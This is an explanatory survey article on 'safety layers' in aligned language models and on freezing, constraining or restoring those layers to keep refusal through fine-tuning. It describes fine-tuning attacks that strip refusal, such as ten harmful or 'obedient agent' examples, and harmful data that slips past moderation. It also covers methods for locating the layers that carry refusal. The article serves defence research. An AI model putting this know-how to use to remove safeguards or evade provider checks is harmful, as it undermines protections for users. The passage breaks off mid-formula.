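# Safety-critical layers in language models and layer-selective fine-tuning to preserve alignment

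## Layers, fine-tuning and the loss of refusal

A large language model is a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed below, and text passes through all of them before the model produces a word. Safety-critical layers, or safety layers, are those that a given method identifies as most important for refusing harmful requests. Researchers are interested in them because a model that a company has trained to refuse such requests can refuse less after a customer trains it a little further on other data. If refusal depends mainly on a few layers, it might be enough to protect those and let the customer's training change the rest.

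A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests turns it into an *aligned model*. Further training on a smaller, more specific dataset is called *fine-tuning*. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes how commercial providers usually align a model once, at considerable expense, and then run a light second round of training on whatever file a customer uploads. They don't repeat the alignment step afterwards, so they are assuming that refusal will survive the fine-tuning.

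### Inside a layer

The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each layer then adds something to every vector, in two steps. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, write the whole operation for layer *l* in one line, which leaves out some rescaling:

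$$r_{l+1} = r_l + A_l(r_l) + F_l\big(r_l + A_l(r_l)\big)$$

Here $r_l$ is the vector that enters the layer, $A_l$ is attention and $F_l$ is the feed-forward part. The term $r_l$ appears by itself on the right because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. A layer whose weights stay fixed will therefore still compute something different if earlier layers change its input, and later layers can add something that cancels its contribution.

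A language model predicts the first token of its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt. By the final layer, that vector has gathered information from the whole request. The model rescales it and multiplies it by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to begin the answer. An opening like "I'm sorry" usually leads to a refusal and one like "Sure" usually doesn't, so the scores at this position strongly influence whether the model refuses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the model's tendency to refuse by taking the highest score among a set of refusal tokens and subtracting the highest score among a set of compliance tokens. Researchers can apply the same calculation to the residual stream at any earlier layer to see roughly where refusal tokens begin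 to outscore compliance tokens.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning shows the model prompts paired with target answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. With $\theta$ for the aligned weights, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the target answer. The change $\Delta\theta$ is the *update*. Nothing in the sum rewards keeping the refusals that the model already had, unless the customer's data happen to contain some.

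Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W + BA$. The rank is the inner dimension of that product. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 addition to it has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of that total. Training fewer numbers takes less memory, and the low rank also restricts how each matrix can change. Users can apply LoRA to every layer or only to some.

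### The 2023 demonstration and what followed

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the standard demonstration that fine-tuning undoes refusal. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully carries out the request). The table shows the share of answers graded 5 before and after fine-tuning.

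| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and, for Llama, took five weight updates. The "obedient agent" examples taught the model only a new name and a habit of opening with a promise to obey, and contained nothing toxic. One pass through Alpaca or Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, also weakened refusal, though much less than the harmful data did.

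Perhaps little of that last effect is inevitable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and cut the share of harmful prompts that drew no refusal phrase from 16.0% to 4.6%, without lowering scores for general helpfulness. They did this just by choosing better training settings, such as a lower learning rate (smaller steps) and a larger batch (more examples averaged into each step). On Alpaca, the same approach cut the share from 18.5% to 8.1%, with a small drop in helpfulness. Fine-tuning on ORCA, a third harmless dataset, did almost no harm even with the original settings.

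In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that across three models and seven specific tasks, a tenfold higher learning rate weakened refusal considerably more than the lower rate did, but also tended to give better accuracy on the task. A customer who tunes for accuracy may therefore choose the higher rate without knowing that it is riskier.

Guo and colleagues report the most drastic recent figures for harmless data. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after the same 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer unsafe answers under LoRA, with 9.1% after 5,000 examples. Harsh training settings probably account for part of the 75.4%. The full fine-tuning used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues had found to be too high on an older Llama, and in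 the same run the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a larger loss of general knowledge than 100 harmless examples should cause.

Some of the refusal behaviour lost in fine-tuning is easy to recover. Guo and colleagues took a Llama model that had received extra safety training and then lost its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Forcing its answers to begin with a phrase like "I'm sorry" reduced the share of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing the weights. The model had evidently kept at least some of its ability to recognise harmful requests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether frontier models behave the same way.

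### Who is doing the fine-tuning

Results on protecting refusal look very different depending on whose data the model is learning from. Papers commonly describe the training file as a mixture, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) does:

$$D_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,D_B + p\,D_H$$

with harmless data $D_B$, harmful data $D_H$ and a harmful fraction $p$. The number of harmful examples, the *dose*, is a separate quantity. Five per cent of 100 examples is 5, and five per cent of 10,000 is 500.

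An honest user with harmless data has $p = 0$. In this case, a defence only has to stop fine-tuning from eroding refusal as a side effect. Kim and colleagues show that better fine-tuning settings are an alternative that requires no added method, so a defence has to be judged against them.

An honest user may also include a few harmful examples in the file by accident, perhaps from scraped forum posts or logs of real conversations. *Antibody* (2026) notes that users may inject harmful data unintentionally. In this case, $p$ is small and unintended.

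A user who wants to remove refusal sets $p$, picks the examples and can adapt to whatever the provider does. An attacker who works through a provider may keep plenty of harmless examples in the training data, because good performance on the stated task hides the loss of safety. An attacker who has the weights of an open model does not need to hide anything and can ignore any rule about which layers to train.

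Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, distinguish accidental contamination from deliberate attack because a defence that works against one can be useless against the other. The provider can't reliably tell which kind of user it has. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful instructions, and none of the tools they tried flagged the "obedient agent" examples. An attacker can even use a harmless dataset. Li and colleagues selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples that their method rated most damaging, and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on them raised its share of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 3.5% to 39.0%, compared with 18.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random ones.

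### Measuring refusal, harm and capability

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model explicitly declines. Researchers usually count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is fast but leads to obvious mistakes. In one case that Qi and colleagues describe, a model gave instructions for attacking a website and ended by saying that such attacks are illegal. The keyword search counted the answer as safe because it contained the word "illegal".

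The *unsafe rate* is the share of answers that a second model, the judge, labels harmful. A common judge is Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this purpose. GPT-4 gives a finer measure, a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, and papers report either the average score or the share of 5s. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with their own ratings of 400 answers. Agreement was moderate on the full scale (Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and rose to 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful.

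A model's unsafe rate can differ from the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. Lee and colleagues compared the two measures on 91,090 answers to harmful requests and found that they disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. A model can respond to a dangerous question with general information and a warning, which counts as a failure to refuse but not as harm. Papers use "attack success rate" for both measures, so readers can't interpret the figure without knowing how the researchers scored the answers.

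Two further measures are needed because a method can preserve refusal while making the model less useful. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest, the usual benchmark for it, has 250 such prompts. Without this measure, a useless model that declines everything would get a perfect score. *Task accuracy* is performance on whatever the user was fine-tuning for. It matters because preventing the model from learning anything during fine-tuning is the surest way to preserve refusal.

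Lost capability can also distort the safety score itself. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. One of these, ARC, consists of school science questions where the right answer is a single letter. After training on it, Qwen-3-4B's unsafe rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the researchers read the answers of one such checkpoint (a saved set of weights), they found that it had lost the ability to hold a conversation and was largely replying to harmful requests with single letters, many of which Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

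The error can also run the other way, making a damaged model look safer. Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its share of 5s fell from 31.8% after one pass through the data to 23.0% after five. They tentatively attribute this to overfitting, since an answer has to be competent to earn a 5 and a degraded model writes fewer competent answers of any kind. A defence that damages the model could look protective for the same reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model, so that readers can spot gibberish. They also found that the choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

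### The idea under test

The case for protecting particular layers is a short chain of reasoning:

1. An aligned model's refusals depend on certain layers.
2. Fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing those layers.
3. So protecting those layers will preserve refusal.

If disabling a layer stops a model from refusing harmful requests, then the model as it stands needs that layer to refuse. It doesn't follow that fine-tuning removes refusal by changing that layer. Even if ordinary fine-tuning does, training with the layer frozen may remove refusal by changing other layers, because every unfrozen layer still writes to the same residual stream. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the result could easily differ between fine-tuning on 5 harmful examples and on 500.

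A provider can protect safety-critical layers by freezing, constraining or restoring them. Freezing leaves the chosen layers unchanged and trains the rest; Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT) is the best-known method of this kind. Constraining lets the chosen layers change, but only by a little or only in certain directions. Restoring moves the chosen layers back towards their aligned state after training. In the scheme of *Surgery* (2026), which sorts defences by the stage at which they act, freezing and constraining belong to the fine-tuning stage and restoring to the stage after it. The provider has to control the training run to freeze or constrain a layer, but restoring can work from the weights before and after fine-tuning, so a provider can try it on a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned.

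## How safety layers were defined and first located

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a procedure for finding the layers behind refusal, and later work usually starts from it. The paper defines safety layers as a small, contiguous set of layers in the middle of an aligned model that the model needs to tell malicious queries from normal ones. An earlier version, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), covered only fine-tuning on ordinary data or on harmless-looking data that plant a hidden trigger. The 2025 version covers fine-tuning attacks more generally.

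Safety layers are defined by their role in telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while a provider cares whether the model refuses the harmful ones. The procedure for locating the layers uses both criteria. It compares the angles between internal states to find a rough range, then counts refusals to fix the edges. Li, Yao and colleagues ran it on four aligned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

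### Comparing pairs of prompts

The researchers begin with 100 normal and 100 malicious questions. They put each one into the model's chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins, and record the vector at the last token after every layer. The template always ends with the same token, so this vector starts out identical in all 200 prompts. Any later difference must come from the words of the question, through attention. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a set of seminar slides that shares the paper's title, Baek presents this as the puzzle behind the method: the same final token leads to an answer in one case and a refusal in another, so the two cases must diverge somewhere in the network.

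To find out where, the researchers draw random pairs of questions, 500 times over. Some pairs consist of two normal questions, others of a normal and a malicious one. Writing $v_l(a)$ for the last-token vector of question $a$ at layer $l$, the angle between two questions is

$$\theta_l(a,b)=\arccos\frac{v_l(a)\cdot v_l(b)}{\lVert v_l(a)\rVert\,\lVert v_l(b)\rVert}$$

and the mean angular gap at that layer is

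$$g_l=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500}\Big[\theta_l(n_k,m_k)-\theta_l(n'_k,n''_k)\Big]$$

where each $n$ is a normal question and each $m$ a malicious one. Two normal questions already differ in topic and wording, so their vectors also drift apart with depth. Subtracting their angle leaves only the extra distance between normal and malicious questions.

The gap stays close to zero in the first few layers, widens quickly, then levels off. The rough range runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off. It excludes the later layers, even though the gap is just as large there, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added to it, so a wide gap at layer 25 may come entirely from layer 10.

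In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the procedure on the same four models, with the original malicious questions and with nine new sets from a public collection. The curves had the same three phases each time, at nearly the same layers.

But they kept the same 100 normal questions throughout, so the gap in their replication could still reflect vocabulary or topic. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier based only on which words occur almost perfectly separates the harmful instructions in AdvBench from the ordinary ones in Alpaca, two datasets that researchers often contrast. It scored 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The comparison with base models, discussed below, best addresses this concern.

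### Moving the edges of the band

A curve that levels off gradually doesn't give a precise boundary. To find one, Li, Yao and colleagues multiply all the weights in a range of layers by a constant $\alpha$ close to 1 and look at how the model's answers change. They assume that strengthening the layers that make the model cautious should make it more cautious, and weakening them should make it less so.

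In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling layers 7–12 by 1.2 cut the number of malicious queries the model answered from 29 to 9. This is decent evidence that the range is related to refusal. But scaling layers 6–12 also gave 9, so this count is not enough to determine whether layer 6 belongs in the range. An aligned model already refuses most malicious queries, and scaling removes most of the remaining answers, which leaves too few to compare similar ranges.

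The researchers therefore switched to over-refusal, which they call over-rejection. They wrote 721 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding verbs (Li, Su and colleagues give the number as 731). An aligned model refuses some of these and answers others, so the count can move in either direction. The search then goes as follows:

1. Take the rough range from the angle curves and choose a factor $\alpha$ for the model.
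2. Hold the lower edge still and move the upper edge one layer at a time. For each candidate range, scale its weights and count the refusals among the harmless prompts.
3. Keep the upper edge at which the count peaks.
4. Hold that edge still and move the lower edge in the same way.

If $\alpha$ is below 1, scaling weakens the layers, and the search uses the lowest count instead. Phi-3-mini needed this version, with $\alpha = 0.8$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search included layer 6 and stopped at layer 12, which resolved the tie left by the malicious queries.

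Over-refusal should rise with each safety layer added to the scaled range, then fall from its peak when the range extends to layers that have little to do with safety. Scaling those layers also strengthens other computations, so safety-related weights make up a smaller part of what the scaling amplifies.

Scaling a layer's weights by 1.2 can increase its outputs by much more than 20%. In a Llama layer, the information that attention copies from earlier tokens passes through two weight matrices, so scaling both multiplies it by about 1.44. The feed-forward part combines three matrices, so its output can grow by a factor of around 1.7. The scaled layers, as many as nine in a row, therefore add much more to the residual stream than they normally would.

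### The four bands

The search ended with these bands. The last column gives the part of the network each band occupies, measured from the input and assuming layer numbering starts at 0.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Number | Share of layers | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 7 | 22% | 19–41% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 9 | 28% | 19–47% |
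| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 6 | 33% | 33–67% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 5 | 16% | 34–50% |

Lee and colleagues count layers from 0 (their layers 0–17 are 18 layers) and use these bands unchanged, so "layer 6" in their experiments is the seventh layer. If the original numbering starts at 1, each band sits one layer earlier than the table shows. The widths and shares are the same either way, but the numbering is worth checking before freezing a published band, because an error of one layer leaves one end of the band unprotected.

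"Middle" describes these bands only loosely. Gemma's band straddles the midpoint, but the other three lie in the first half of the network. The bands for Llama-3 and Phi-3 share only two layers, although both models have 32. The band's location in one model therefore does not reliably predict its location in another, and a provider would have to repeat the search for each new model.

Li, Yao and colleagues use the bands to divide an aligned model into three stages. The early layers do preliminary processing of the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the remaining layers analyse the meaning of the request. They also look at attention scores, which suggest a distinct region in the middle of the network.

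The evidence supports the boundaries between these stages better than it supports their names. A flat curve after the safety layers shows that normal and malicious questions have stopped moving apart, but not what the later layers are doing. It also seems odd to place the detection of malice before the understanding of meaning, since telling a harmful request from a harmless one often depends on what it means. Over-refusal does fit this order to some extent, since a model that reacts to the word "kill" before working out that it refers to a Python process would wrongly refuse the request. This explanation is plausible, but the angle curves don't test it.

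### Sensitivity and dependence

The argument for protecting safety layers assumes that refusal depends on them. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the number of refusals when the weights of a band of layers are multiplied by $\alpha$. Dependence is $R(1)-R(0)$, the difference between the normal model and one in which the band adds nothing and the residual stream passes through unchanged. The search instead compares values of $R$ at a factor such as 1.2, so it measures how sensitive refusals are to a change around the normal setting rather than dependence.

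Scaling a layer can change whether a model refuses a prompt even if the model doesn't need that layer to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever a warning signal exceeds 1, and two layers contribute to the signal. Each layer contributes 1.2 for a harmful request and 0.48 for a borderline harmless prompt. The harmless prompt's total is 0.96, so the model answers it. Scaling the first layer's contribution by 1.2 raises that total to about 1.06, and the model now refuses. The search would therefore mark the first layer as a safety layer. But if that layer were removed, the harmful request would still get a signal of 1.2 from the other layer, which is enough for a refusal.

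There are good reasons to keep $\alpha$ near 1. Deleting seven layers would probably damage a model's language as well as its refusals, which would make a fall in refusals hard to interpret. A moderate change is more likely to leave the model fluent, but it can show only that strengthening these layers makes the model refuse more.

Whether this should count as *safety* depends on how closely over-refusal tracks the refusal of harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the two moved in the same direction, and scaling the range also reduced the number of malicious queries answered. Other evidence suggests that the connection is loose. Lee and colleagues attacked models and then repaired them. One set of repaired models had 94% refusal on AdvBench with under 1% over-refusal on XSTest, while another repair reached 98% refusal with 66% over-refusal. These results don't directly describe what scaling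 does, because the models had been attacked and repaired, but they show that two models can refuse nearly the same share of harmful requests and very different shares of harmless ones.

The search is also likely to miss some layers that fit the definition. Counting over-refusals can find layers that raise an alarm, but it is likely to leave out layers that correct a false one. Suppose a layer recognises "kill a Python process" as a harmless programming question and cancels a false alarm from earlier layers. This layer helps the model tell malicious queries from normal ones, as the definition requires. But strengthening it would *lower* over-refusal, so the search would put the edge of the band just before it.

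### Repeating the search

Li, Su and colleagues had much more trouble with the boundary search than with the angle curves. The original code for deciding whether an answer was a refusal was not available, so they built two substitutes, a keyword search and a GPT-4 judge. One of the researchers checked both against 100 answers from each model, classified by hand. The judge's labels closely matched the hand labels for all four models, with Cohen's kappa between 0.88 and 0.98. The keyword search was less accurate, with kappa as low as 0.70 for gemma.

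They could not reproduce the original number of refusals for Llama-2 with either method, even before any scaling. For Llama-3, the counts during the search differed in size from the published ones. For Phi-3, where the aim is to find the lowest count, the minimum seemed to come at the last layer instead of layer 15. Scoring probably explains some of these differences, since keyword counts depend on the exact phrases in the list. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because a judge that agrees closely with a human reader also gives different results.

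They then tried the search on two further sets of harmless prompts, drawn evenly from the ten categories of OR-Bench, a large over-refusal benchmark. If the band is a property of the model, its upper edge should stay at roughly the same layer. The peaks for Llama-2 fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with an original upper edge of 14. For Llama-3 they fell at 13, 16 and 28, compared with 12. Gemma's curve on the original prompts was too smooth to give a precise edge, and Phi-3 had no clear minimum on either new set.

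A peak at layer 13 instead of 12 hardly matters and might even be a difference in numbering. A peak at layer 28 is a more serious problem for the method, because a band from layer 6 to layer 28 covers more than two thirds of Llama-3. Li, Su and colleagues also moved only the upper edge of each band, so the lower edges remain untested. The choice of prompts could explain the different peaks, since OR-Bench covers many kinds of borderline request, whereas the first prompt set concentrated on dangerous verbs. But if the result changes with the type of harmless prompt, the search is finding layers that matter for that type, and a provider would have no obvious way to choose the right one.

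Li, Su and colleagues reported that the method failed to identify a safety region. They had set three requirements for a useful region: changing it should change safety behaviour, changing it should leave other abilities alone, and different datasets should lead to the same region. The angle curves do well on the third requirement, but the boundary search does badly. The researchers suggest that a safety region, if it exists, might be a rough area without a precise boundary. That seems to fit their results for layers better than concluding that no region exists. A provider could allow for a fuzzy boundary by protecting a few extra layers on each side, though this would somewhat limit what the model can learn.

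Li, Su and colleagues also take the multiple peaks as evidence that the band doesn't have to be contiguous. When over-refusal rises, falls and then rises again as the upper edge moves, the layers that contribute may be separated by less relevant ones. This isn't conclusive, because the effect of scaling a layer depends on which earlier layers the researchers have already scaled.

The original search also couldn't have shown whether the safety layers are contiguous, because it considers only unbroken ranges. A 32-layer model has 528 of these, out of more than four billion possible sets of layers. The search would return a contiguous band even if the layers that mattered most were 7, 11 and 24. It also starts from the region where the angle gap widens and moves one edge at a time, so the result will tend to stay near that region. Contiguity may be a reasonable assumption, since neighbouring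 layers often have related functions, but the four bands can't be evidence for it.

### Did alignment create the layers?

Li, Yao and colleagues repeated the angle measurement on the base versions of Llama-3, Llama-2 and gemma. They could not include Phi-3 because its developer has not released a base version. They found no such gap between normal and malicious questions in any part of the network, and concluded that safety layers are a product of alignment.

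The comparison with base models is the best evidence that something about alignment, not just vocabulary, makes malicious questions stand out. A base model receives the same words as its aligned version, so if differences in wording were enough to produce the gap, it should have appeared in the base model too.

Lee and colleagues compared base and aligned models with a different measure and got a very different impression. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They took 200 of each from one collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, to make the two groups more alike in style. They gave each aligned model and its base version identical input tokens, including the chat template, so that only the weights differed. They fitted the probe on the last-token vectors at four depths and tested it on held-out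 prompts.

Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The first number in each cell is for the base model, and the second is for the aligned model.

| Depth in the network | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.915 → 0.958 | 0.907 → 0.946 | 0.931 → 0.961 |
| 45% | 0.944 → 0.972 | 0.932 → 0.970 | 0.941 → 0.969 |
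| 60% | 0.936 → 0.971 | 0.944 → 0.976 | 0.943 → 0.972 |
| 75% | 0.937 → 0.965 | 0.944 → 0.976 | 0.943 → 0.969 |

A classifier given only the words of these prompts scored 0.834–0.846. The base models score clearly higher, so even without any training to refuse, they represent something about harmfulness beyond vocabulary. Alignment improves the score at every depth. The improvement roughly halves the share of pairs that the probe misranks, though it looks small because the scores are already near 1.

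A probe can easily find a difference that barely shows in the angles. The angle depends on all 4,096 numbers in a vector, so a distinction that takes up a small part of the vector hardly changes it. A probe can detect that distinction because it can measure the vectors along just the direction where the two groups differ.

As a hypothetical example, suppose every question's vector has the same shared component of length 10, plus a question-specific component of length 5 spread randomly over 4,096 dimensions. The vectors for two normal questions are then about 36.9° apart. If malicious questions also have a component of length 1 in one fixed direction, the angle between a normal and a malicious question is only about 0.3° larger, which would be hard to see on a plot. But the random variation between questions along that direction is only about 0.08. The difference of 1 is more than 12 times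 as large, so a probe would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

If alignment then lengthened the malicious component from 1 to 5, the angular gap would grow to about 6.2°, roughly twenty times as wide. The probe's score, already near its maximum, could hardly change. Alignment would have greatly enlarged a distinction that already existed, but someone who saw only the angles would think it had created the distinction, and someone who saw only the probe's score would think it had done almost nothing.

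Something like this probably explains most of the disagreement, though the two groups also used different models and prompts. Measuring angles and probe scores on the same models would show how much disagreement remains.

The claim that alignment creates safety layers is therefore too broad. Pretraining already gives a model much of what it needs to recognise harmful requests. Alignment seems to make that information far more prominent in the vector at the last token, and the angle curves suggest that this happens mainly over a limited range of layers. Alignment also trains the model to refuse such requests. It may well have created the safety layers if the term means the layers that strengthen the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or connect it to refusal. But the published definition is closer to the layers that make the distinction possible, and much of that ability existed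 before alignment.

The probe scores help little in choosing between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement from alignment was largest at layer 9, inside the band that Li, Yao and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B. But it was only slightly larger there, at 0.043 compared with 0.027–0.035 at later layers. One would expect a similar improvement at every later depth if the model strengthens the distinction early and the residual stream then carries it forward. Since the shallowest probe was at layer 9, these results can't show where the strengthening begins.

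A model can also still recognise harmful requests after it has almost stopped refusing them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six aligned models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut refusal rates to 6% or less. They then applied probes fitted on the original models, unchanged, to the fine-tuned ones. The AUROC was still between 0.750 and 0.995, and in 67 of 72 measurements it beat the classifier that had only the words. The scores had often shifted too far for the probe's old cut-off to work (its accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72), but harmful prompts still tended to rank above harmless ones. The fine-tuned models therefore kept much of the ability that the definition uses to identify safety layers, even though they complied with harmful requests.

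## Other ways of locating the layers, and why they disagree

Scaling a band of layers shows how sensitive refusal is to that band, but not whether refusal requires it. Other researchers have looked for safety layers by removing layers, scaling them one at a time, training a classifier on each layer's output, and comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. These methods point to different parts of the network.

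### Removing layers

Removing a layer means letting the residual stream pass by it unchanged. If the model then stops refusing, it needed that layer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, tried this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench. Their procedure is as follows:

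1. Pick a harmful prompt and a starting layer.
2. Remove that layer, then that layer and the next one, and so on up to half the network, reading the model's answer each time.
3. When an answer is harmful, record the removed layers as candidates.
4. Repeat for other starting layers and prompts, then keep the layers that come up most often.

Removing certain layers made all four models answer many more harmful requests. The layers identified most often were 4–6 in Llama-2-7B and 2–6 in Mistral-7B, and later layers were rarely among them. The researchers chose to include three layers for Llama and five for Mistral, so the widths of these sets mean little.

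The early position is probably not a side effect of the counting. In a 32-layer model, a layer near the middle belongs to about twice as many removable ranges as layer 5 does, so if harmful answers appeared at random, the count would be highest near the middle.

It is harder to say why the model needs the early layers, because some of them are also crucial for understanding the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues note. A model that only half understands a request may fail to refuse it for that reason alone. This seems to happen in some of their examples. After losing layers 7–11, Llama-2-7B responded to a request about siphoning gas by suggesting that the user find a gas station and fill up a tank, which GPT-4, the judge, counted as a successful attack. Removing more layers can also turn a successful attack into a failed one. Without layers 3–5, the same model told a racist joke on request, but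 without layers 3–6 its response was too muddled to count as a success.

A useful control would be to ask the damaged model harmless questions of similar difficulty. If it answers those equally poorly, the missing layers matter for language in general, not specifically for safety.

Zhao and colleagues used their result to build Layer-specific Editing, a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. It trains the located layers and a few middle ones so that the vectors at certain late layers already produce refusals when converted into tokens. In Mistral-7B, five kinds of jailbreak had succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time, and the edit cut their average success rate to 11.3%.

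They also edited single layers of Mistral-7B. The jailbreak method PAIR succeeded 85.0% of the time against the original model, but only 12.3% after they edited layer 4, 19.0% after layer 13 and 78.4% after layer 26. Layer 13 was not among the five layers they had identified by removing layers, yet editing it helped nearly as much as editing layer 4. Editing a layer can therefore strengthen refusal even if refusal doesn't currently depend on that layer.

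### Scaling one layer up and down

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, went back to scaling, but changed one layer at a time and in both directions. SLDR is a method for repairing a model after fine-tuning, and it uses the scaling test to choose which layers to repair. Let $c_l^{+}(\alpha)$ be the number of refusals when all the attention and feed-forward weights in layer $l$ are multiplied by $1+\alpha$, and $c_l^{-}(\alpha)$ the number when they are multiplied by $1-\alpha$. The layer's score is

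$$\kappa_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

The test prompts are harmless but contain alarming words, as in "kill time", so every refusal counted in this formula is an over-refusal. A score of +200 means the strengthened model refused 20 more prompts than the weakened one at $\alpha = 0.1$, or 40 more at $\alpha = 0.2$. Testing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 22 minutes, so the procedure is quick enough to repeat for every new model.

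In that model, the five layers with the largest absolute scores were 13 (+200), 12 (−185), 10 (+180), 8 (−170) and 15 (+135). Many other layers scored close to zero. The new finding is that some scores are negative. Strengthening layer 12 makes the model refuse less, while strengthening the next layer makes it refuse more. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B also had both positive and negative layers.

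This complicates the search that Li, Yao and colleagues used to define safety layers, because scaling a whole band may have combined effects with opposite signs. Their band for Llama-3-8B, layers 6–12, would include both of the strongest negative layers in Llama-3.1 and leave out the strongest positive one. The two results would fit better if they had numbered layers from 1, because the band would then stop just before the negative layer 12. But these are different models, and the effects of scaling several layers at once do not necessarily add up.

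Zhang and colleagues describe the negative layers as suppressing refusal. The test shows this only for harmless prompts, where a layer that counteracts mistaken refusals would also get a negative score. Researchers would need to run the same test on harmful prompts to find out whether a negative layer suppresses refusal there too.

The score has two smaller problems. First, the keyword search that counts refusals includes the phrase "it's important to", which also appears in many helpful answers, so a layer that only makes the model's tone more cautious could appear to increase refusals. Second, the formula takes the maximum of two results, which is the stronger one for a positive layer but the one closer to zero for a negative layer. Layer 12's score of −185 is therefore the milder of its two values, and the formula may understate negative layers in general. Taking the value furthest from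 zero would fix this.

### Training a classifier on each layer

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, leave the model's weights alone and ask how well each layer's output separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They collect the vector at the last token after every layer for 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless prompts. For each layer they train a linear classifier on 80% of the vectors and test it on the other 20%. Their score is the average loss on the test prompts:

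$$\mathcal{A}_l=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\Big[y_i\log p_{l,i}+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_{l,i})\Big]$$

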